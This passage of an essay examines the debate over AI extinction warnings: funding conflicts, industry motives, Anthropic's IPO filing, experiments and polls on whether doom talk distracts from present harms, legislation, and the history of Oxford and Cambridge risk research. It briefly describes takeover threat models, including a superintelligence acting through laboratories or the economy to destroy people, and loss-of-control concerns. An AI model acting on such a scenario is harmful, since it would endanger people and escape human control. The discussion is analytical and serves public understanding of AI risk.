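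Thayer says that the operation was meant to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion" and that the donors behind it are investors in Anthropic, but regulation that severe would wipe out the value of their shares. His theory therefore works only if the campaign fails at its stated aim and leads to a milder law that suits the large companies. That could happen, but donors who wanted such a law could have funded a campaign for it.

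### What the companies have done about the alarm

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi and shares many of the institutes' fears, thinks AI companies' treatment of their staff disproves the theory that they promote fear as marketing. The safety group Palisade Research published interviews about extinction with current and former AI company employees, most of whom had already left. Mowshowitz says companies discourage current staff from speaking, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, and that Anthropic is among the strictest. A company that wanted to frighten the public would have no reason to do this.

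Hubinger and Marks spoke out while still employed at Anthropic, which weakens the argument a little. Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026) reports Marks's remark that more senior people at Anthropic tend to be more worried. This could be because people grow more frightened as they learn more, or because those with the most shares have the most reason to sound frightened. Coxon's report that they say the same things in private supports the first explanation, but he is only one witness. Lambert suggests another possibility, that many of them are sincere but wrong. He says that people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

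OpenAI has treated some of the people who raise the alarm as opponents. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI wanted to know who funded its critics and whether Musk was behind them. Calvin, who a year later would be among the first to share Coxon's post, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home and that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defended this as a reasonable step because Encode had taken Musk's side in court.

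OpenAI's subpoenas are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry welcomes alarm. They suggest that its lawyers took seriously a narrower commercial theory, that one company might use alarm against another. Musk has founded a competitor to OpenAI and paid for AI safety research, so the theory was not absurd, but OpenAI hardly needed a critic's private messages to look into it.

The industry has also spent heavily against regulation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president has backed, spent millions against midterm candidates who had regulated AI or tried to. OpenAI denies responsibility for the fund. The fund's sister organisation, Build American AI, had an agency offer influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Part of the industry does promote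 fear, then, but the fear it has paid to promote is of China. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project have also linked Build American AI to two X accounts supposedly on opposite sides of the argument, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", the second of which used violent rhetoric. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people on the industry's side were posing as a doomer, which would make real doomers look dangerous.

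The best evidence for the capture theory is an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Within days of Coxon's resignation, he proposed that the leading companies slow down voluntarily, and, according to PJ Media, he also asked for government guardrails and legal protections. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed, although Musk had just been calling the warnings a psychological operation. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, so critics could reasonably ask what the company had given up by calling for restraint.

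Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Amodei and opposed a broad slowdown. Each had a commercial reason, since Meta was trying to catch up and Nvidia sells the chips. Some of the companies that would supposedly gain from regulation were therefore fighting it. The effect of Amodei's proposal on competition would also depend on its details. A limit on only the most advanced models would hold back the leaders while smaller rivals caught up, whereas an expensive licence for everyone would hold back the smaller rivals and help the leaders stay ahead.

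So far the politics has not gone the companies' way, so if they planned the alarm as marketing, it has worked badly. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI later that month, an observer whose notes Mowshowitz reprints thought that every senator present wanted much harsher legal liability for developers, the opposite of legal protection. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. Much of this was a response to the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI caused, rather than to warnings about AI. Mowshowitz also cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow or stop.

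### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to buyers, offers a check on the claim that talk of extinction attracts capital. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body dealt with risks, compared with 48 on the business itself. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their product might cause human extinction. The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated 26 October, had 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

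These pages are weak evidence of either marketing or candour. Jay Ritter, who studies such listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a strong legal motive to do so, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a known danger. Anthropic had said publicly for years that AI might be catastrophic, so its lawyers could hardly leave that out.

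thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public filing, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic seems to have expected that fear of extinction would not help sell shares and that buyers would prefer something closer to a normal company. A cynic could reply that a firm hoping for regulatory capture would frighten lawmakers while soothing investors. But Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, which a ban of the kind Coxon or Sanders wanted would prevent.

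A milder commercial claim, that Anthropic gains something from moderate alarm, is easier to believe. Axios has reported that Anthropic knows its valuation depends on its brand as the "safe" alternative to its rivals. That brand is worth more when customers and recruits believe AI is dangerous. But the company doesn't benefit when one of its own researchers says it is as reckless as the others. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's warning as a problem for the listing, and the company responded by advertising its precautions.

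### The donors' shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported some of the groups that spread Coxon's message. According to the newsletter amuse, the fund's recommendations for 2025 included $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, which is separate from Wildeford's similarly named employer. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

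Moskovitz and Tallinn say, in Ough's summary, that they invested to help steer a company that presented itself from the start as a more virtuous alternative to OpenAI. This motive is believable for 2021, when Anthropic was tiny and its founders had just left OpenAI, but it is a weaker reason to keep the shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders will largely control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust set up to guard its mission. That would leave early outside investors with little influence over the company.

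The donors' shares give them a reason to prefer mild critics of AI companies to radical ones, which is a different conflict of interest from the one Thayer describes. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives $10 million to a group that campaigns for a halt. If the group succeeds and the shares lose half their value, the donor loses $500 million on top of the donation. Moskovitz's foundation has funded MIRI, which wants such a halt. A donor who cared only about the shares would avoid MIRI and support groups that praise careful companies and ask for moderate rules. For people who fear extinction, a bias toward mild critics may be a more serious complaint than catastrophism.

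The same conflict could soon affect far more money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan stresses that this is a modelled projection, covers giving to every cause, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock market listings.

Alina Maria Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming dependent on the value of those companies. This matters even if nobody gives an improper instruction, because a research group that finds a dangerous flaw in a model may lower the price of the shares that pay for its next grant, and its staff will know that. Some of the new donors will also be AI company employees, who may sincerely think their employer is the responsible one. Donors could reduce the problem by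 selling their shares early and investing the money outside AI, though they would lose any later gains.

### Whether the warnings sped up the race

An older complaint is that people at the existential-risk institutes helped to create the companies they now fear. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, writes in its October 2026 article *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere both among the people developing AI and among those sounding the alarm. He finds it bizarre that one industry calls its product essential, inevitable and possibly fatal to everyone.

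Much of the connection between the alarm and the AI companies is historical. Around 2010 few respectable scientists would discuss machines as capable as people, but Yudkowsky's institute held conferences on the subject. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through that circle, and Tallinn also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk and Altman started OpenAI the next year, partly because they feared what Google might do with its lead. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff who were worried about the company's direction left to found Anthropic. Each new company was supposed to be the safe one but also added to the competition. Coxon describes Anthropic as a company that races because it trusts nobody else to win, a description that would also have fitted OpenAI in 2015.

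In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI, by interesting many people in the idea, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to tease a critic, but his account fits the sequence of events and Ough's suspicion that Bostrom's storytelling helped men like Altman see what such machines might do.

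This is the best support for the claim that the idea of godlike AI attracts capital, since it did attract founders and investors. But the people who spread the idea were mostly trying to prevent a disaster. Their effect on when advanced AI arrives is impossible to measure. Google was already hiring the leading researchers, and faster chips and larger datasets would have arrived anyway, so the warnings probably brought the race forward by a few years at most. Someone who thinks those years were needed to solve alignment would still consider that a heavy loss.

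Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who share the fear of an AI catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has criticised effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy in particular, for their entanglement with Anthropic. In a forum post, he said he still thought the movement had probably reduced the danger from AI on balance, but was highly uncertain.

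## Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Three days after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues posted a reply on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-generated pictures and text, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these. They complained that FLI had ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people affected, such as immigrants who face automated border controls and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output, to have a say in the debate.

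Others made the same complaint that year. In May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the same university as FHI, warned readers about sci-fi "dressed up as science". In June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, replied to them in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why we shouldn't care about both. His title refers to the risk-management principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Price was defending his own field, but his question is fair. Anyone who says that talk of extinction is a distraction has to show that it takes attention or resources away from other harms.

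Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender argued that talk of extinction distracts regulators from other harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care, and accused companies of steering officials towards imaginary scenarios instead. Bender made a similar charge to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In the Scientific American article, they also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers at random, and denied that the models could reason, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the distraction argument doesn't depend on that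 premise, since a real danger can also take up more than its share of attention.

AlgorithmWatch makes the most developed case that talk of extinction crowds out other harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that research on present and future harms could help each other in principle. They argue that longtermism prevents this, because in its calculations no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh extinction. They add that worry about extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten this year's profits. They also suspect that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a serious threat, though they admit that this suspicion needs empirical research.

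Their account of the arithmetic fits Bostrom's papers well, but not everyone who warns about AI. Yudkowsky's case, for example, rests on the deaths of people now alive. Either way, a theory that ranks extinction first does damage only if it changes what people worry about, what lawmakers do or where money goes.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds the causal step weak. Investment in AI and fear of extinction rose together, but ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for both. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms.

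### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024 (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

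Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

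The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look significant by luck. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
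|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
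| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. It did not reliably make them less worried about anything else, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Critics would predict such a fall, because a biased hiring program may look trivial to someone who has just read about the end of the world. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Based on its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true change among those participants was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4. The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results, in which Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent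 evidence of distraction.

Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction ought to score higher than misinformation on any scale of impact. Either the participants rated the impact of everything highly or they didn't picture extinction very literally, so the experiment may not show how people react to a warning they fully believe.

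Participants in the experiment read five short items once and answered straight away, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, so everyone had probably seen such headlines before. More importantly, participants could give both kinds of harm the highest rating, but editors have limited front-page space and senators can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat chatbots as human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is about as much as the data can support.

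### What people fear most

Americans worry more about everyday harms from AI than about catastrophe. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 64% feared job losses, 56% feared losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% feared misinformation. A rogue AI destroying civilisation ranked last, at 27%. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to want job losses to rank first.

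Fear of extinction has since grown. A month before the midterm elections, and three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between this figure and the 27% in Anthropic's survey probably owes a lot to wording. Anthropic's respondents were comparing several fears, while Quinnipiac asked about this one directly, and it is easy to say that one is somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a poll taken earlier in September.

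Worry about jobs has risen along with worry about extinction, when it should have fallen if one fear were pushing out the other. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%, according to Pew surveys reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The campaign against data centres, which is about electricity bills, water and noise, also flourished.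 An earlier Quinnipiac poll found that 65% opposed having a data centre in their community, as reported in Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*.

These trends make it unlikely that talk of extinction distracts much from other harms. They can't rule out some distraction, because concern about jobs might have risen faster without such talk.

Neither kind of fear decides many votes. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy was first, with 84%. The share for AI was 54% among Democratic voters and 34% among Republicans. An AP-NORC poll that month found that about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, half as many as wanted lower living costs to be one (National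 Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war over Trump agenda*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries but that worry is high in the West. This is the broader pattern behind David Sacks's comparison of China with the United States.

### What laws and summits covered

Lawmakers' time is more limited than the public's capacity to worry, so it is more plausible that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from other harms. Their main laws and meetings on AI since 2023 divide as follows.

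| Date | Measure or meeting | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Discrimination, privacy, workers' rights | Safety-test reports on the largest models; checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, Britain | Brief mentions of bias and privacy | Main subject: misuse and loss of control |
| May 2024 | Colorado's AI law | Discrimination in jobs, housing and lending | None |
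| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Inclusion, as one theme | Companies' promises to set danger thresholds |
| August 2024 | European Union's AI Act comes into force | Bans on social scoring and on reading emotions at work; duties for AI in hiring, credit and policing | Duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Jobs, energy use, public-interest AI | A minor theme |
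| May 2025 | Take It Down Act, United States | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | None |
| September 2025 | California's law on the most advanced AI | Little | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Development, skills, access to AI | A minor theme |

Critics were right that talk of extinction crowded out other harms in the autumn of 2023. Britain focused an international summit on the most advanced models, and more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it had marginalised the people AI affected most. But that focus lasted only about a year. By the Paris summit, organisers had moved on to jobs, energy and investment, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

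Legislation supports the distraction argument less than the summits do. European officials drafted the AI Act in 2021 and were still negotiating it when the extinction debate reached newspapers. The European Parliament then added a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which survived into the final text, whereas the rules on discrimination should have shrunk if talk of extinction crowded out other concerns. Negotiators also added duties for powerful general-purpose models. In California in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen laws on deepfakes and other everyday uses of AI but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophes. Congress has passed very little AI legislation, but the Take It Down Act addresses one of the harms on Hanna and Bender's list.

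Loi and colleagues cite Senator Heinrich's fellow as evidence of influence, because Heinrich helped run the Senate's private "Insight Forums" on AI. The fellow may well have had influence, but the agenda shows little sign of it. One of the nine forums was on doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. None of them led to a comprehensive law.

The critics' best example is Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying whether people could lose control of advanced systems. The United States made a similar change. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his officials later planned to remove references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk while keeping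 tests of advanced models for threats to national security. Fear of extinction probably caused neither change. Trump's officials opposed anti-discrimination rules in every field and had no sympathy for people who warn of extinction. The two cases do show that work on catastrophic risk survives a change of government more easily when ministers can call it security, a protection that work on discrimination lacks.

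### Where the money went

Nobody disputes that extinction risk has attracted more philanthropic money than AI ethics. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million in Open Philanthropy funding for AI safety by 2023. It took that number from a forum post, but Campos and Schiff's figure is close. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with about $3.7 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution this year was more than forty times as large.

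The funding gap is smaller in broader comparisons, but it remains. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, work, education and culture. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025 for AI safety, security and field-building. The gap has widened since. These figures leave out universities, governments and companies, which pay for a good deal of research on bias and privacy.

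Even with a large gap, extinction research has crowded out work on discrimination or surveillance only if it took money that work would otherwise have received, and the donors' histories make this unlikely. Global health is Moskovitz and Tuna's biggest cause, so without their worry about AI, the money would more probably have bought malaria nets. If spending on extinction has displaced help for anyone, those who lost out are more likely to be poor people in Africa than Americans refused a mortgage by an algorithm, an objection AI ethics researchers rarely raise.

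Alarm about extinction may even have raised money for work on AI's other harms. During the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave a speech in London arguing that a pensioner who loses health cover to a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. On the same day the White House announced that ten foundations had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Several of them are also behind Humanity AI. The foundations might have given anyway, but the argument about extinction gave them an audience and a reason to distinguish themselves.

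Competition for staff and jobs inside AI companies is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues found fewer research jobs on social effects than on speculative dangers among those that Anthropic and OpenAI advertised in August 2025. This was an informal look at one month's advertisements, and they accepted that the companies were right to test whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons. But a company has one safety budget, so the two kinds of research compete more directly there than among foundations.

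Some research addresses both current harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan argued in the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Independent audits, for example, can catch a discriminatory lending model or a dangerous general-purpose one, and rules that make developers liable for harm apply to both. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, belonged to a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones. But some harms, such as a landlord's software rejecting black tenants, can be stopped without a theory of superintelligence.

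### Doom and resignation

Warnings could also do harm by making people give up. Steven Pinker and *Catastrophism* both raised this concern, and the best experimental evidence comes from research on climate change. A global study described in Scientific American tested messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased the sharing of information on social media the most, by about 12%. But none of the messages made people put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. These results fall short of showing that gloomy messages make people despair.

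Experiments on AI have found small effects. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the nearer dates made respondents slightly more worried about their work but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Respondents may have been resigned to losing their jobs, or they may not have believed the forecasts.

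Some campaigners have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to rouse people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which has paid for warnings about superintelligence, so the finding goes against their employer's interest. The finding also gives campaigners a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

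The September polls show little sign of resignation. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People who had given up would probably not support either measure, although answering a poll takes so little effort that this is weak evidence.

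A less obvious kind of fatalism is the belief that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does. DAIR objected to FLI's suggestion that society must "adapt" to AI's disruptions, and Loi and colleagues complain that debates about aligning superintelligence take its arrival for granted. This criticism applies to Bostrom, who thought stopping new technologies was unrealistic, and to company heads who describe human-level AI as an engineering problem on a schedule. It applies much less to the most pessimistic people in the field, such as MIRI's staff, who campaign for a halt because they think governments could still choose one.

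## How researchers changed the way they speak about catastrophe

In 2008, the sociologist James Hughes asked researchers to check themselves for four mistakes, including fatalism. He did so in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), and repeated the warning in a talk, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, at the Oxford conference where FHI handed out its questionnaire on extinction. The field therefore had a written account of how it might go wrong almost from the start, in a book that FHI's director had co-edited.

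Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, called the underlying habit millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He found it in medieval peasant revolts, revolutionary socialism and forecasts about machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicts that machine intelligence will transform everything by 2045, and that people who adopt the right technologies early may live long enough to upload their minds. Some call this the "Techno-rapture". Hughes also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had noticed that most such predictions fall within the predictor's expected lifetime.

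Two of the mistakes Hughes described are about mood. People expect paradise or doom without enough evidence. The other two are about what people can do. Some believe that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, and others that one person or project has a unique role in saving everybody. Hughes thought people who made these mistakes tended to dismiss ordinary politics as too slow, which made them readier to accept authoritarian leaders. They also divided the world into friends and enemies. He expected violence whenever believers decided that a particular scientist or company had a special part in the end of the world, and he recommended rules for whole fields of technology rather than for individual scientists or companies.

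The alleged threats that led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in 2025 are the kind of thing he feared. Signs that his colleagues took his advice are harder to find. Bostrom, who edited the chapter, published his essay on worldwide surveillance eleven years later.

Hughes thought fear was worth keeping because it could push slow institutions to act. His example was the millennium bug, the computer fault that Pinker later cited as a false alarm. Hughes accepted that the repairs may have cost too much, but many analysts believed they had prevented serious failures. He also gave an example of misplaced fear. In 2005 Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome as a recipe for terrorists. Within a year, American government scientists had used the genome to develop an experimental vaccine.

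As a remedy, he suggested that researchers regularly ask themselves whether they were ignoring evidence that contradicted their mood. He admitted that this could not settle an argument, because people might agree on the four mistakes but disagree about who was making them. Great fear was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Respectability and robots

In 2012, when Huw Price was helping to found the Cambridge centre, he told the Associated Press that the danger from clever technology "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", and that he wanted to bring it into the respectable scientific community. Gizmodo repeated his remarks under a headline about a robot overlord and was anxious to see whether anyone would take him seriously.

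In his essay the following January, Price wrote that worrying about catastrophe had an image problem, like wearing a seat belt in a taxi. People know a belt makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, but they feel caution isn't cool, or they don't want to offend the driver. He was careful not to predict disaster. He said he had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the cab. He also said that a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria found the danger from AI rather far-fetched. He claimed only that he saw no good grounds for confidence that humanity would come through the arrival of superior machines in reasonable shape.

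The founders' reputations helped too. Price held a chair named after Bertrand Russell, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and Martin Rees had been president of the Royal Society. The University of Cambridge still described the subject openly, announcing that the proposed centre would study "extinction-level" risks. Bostrom saw the same advantage in being at Oxford. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, he imagined FHI's researchers as superheroes whose costumes blended in with the academic gowns, and whose "unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wear mortar boards.

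Newspapers sensationalised research at both universities. Besides the headlines about Skynet and hibernating aliens, Sandberg lists one in the *Telegraph* about a search for "three boffins to save the world". He describes "cascades of misunderstanding", in which each report repeated the last one's mistakes. People also misunderstood work on subjects other than catastrophe. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working on an Oxford programme that developed alongside FHI, estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, and many people took this as a forecast of mass unemployment.

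FHI mostly responded by publishing more. Its staff wrote for *New Scientist*, BBC Future and The Conversation, and advised a television series and a museum exhibition. Cartoon channels animated their papers. Researchers also tried to replace the film images with duller ones. Price asked readers to imagine an automated furniture factory that, to make more furniture, seizes resources people need. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an essay explaining that a superintelligence would not need a Terminator-like body. It could act through laboratory equipment, satellites or the economy, and could destroy people as casually as builders destroy ants. This corrects the film image but makes the story more frightening, because people can't shoot a computer network as they could a robot.

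Famous supporters were another mixed blessing. Elon Musk gave money and brought publicity, but Ough writes that his enthusiasm was later held against FHI.

Price also broadened the subject at Cambridge. From 2016 to 2021 he was academic director of a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its name does not refer to danger, and its staff deliberately studied AI's present and long-term effects together. Price wanted critics and people worried about AI in the same building, though he still thought the worry was justified.

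By 2023 Price was less diplomatic. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* he called *Nature*'s dismissal of existential risk "little short of reckless". He wanted a slogan that scientists could use as readily as "correlation is not causation". He also compared the journal's editors to the managers who overruled their engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought one in 100 was more realistic. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggested commercial flying as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI is 38,000 times that rate.

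Price had turned the accusation back on people who dismissed the danger, saying that they had to prove their case. His rule is a sound reason to investigate an unlikely disaster, but it helps much less in choosing a remedy, because remedies can also go badly wrong. Postponing the shuttle launch would have caused NASA some embarrassment, whereas permanently halting AI might lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. Price himself gives the example of criminal courts, which demand strong proof because a false alarm there sends an innocent person to prison.

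### Hope, safety and resilience

In January 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at FHI, proposed the more cheerful idea of existential hope in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They were trying to repair a weakness in Bostrom's definition, which requires that humanity's potential be lost permanently. They asked how to classify a worldwide tyranny from which people have a slight chance of escaping. If it counts as an existential catastrophe and people do escape, the loss was not permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the kind of event that researchers want to prevent.

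Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 before a tyranny begins, a future under the tyranny is worth almost nothing, and people have a one-in-twenty chance of escaping. The expected value falls to about 5 when the tyranny begins, which is a catastrophe. If the last chance of escape then disappears, the value falls to almost nothing, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, it jumps back towards 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and called the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an early eucatastrophe.

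Existential hope was therefore a by-product of a technical argument, and the two men did not present it as a way to improve the field's image. They also called "existential risk" jargon and recommended the blunter "extinction risk" wherever it would do, because everyone understands it.

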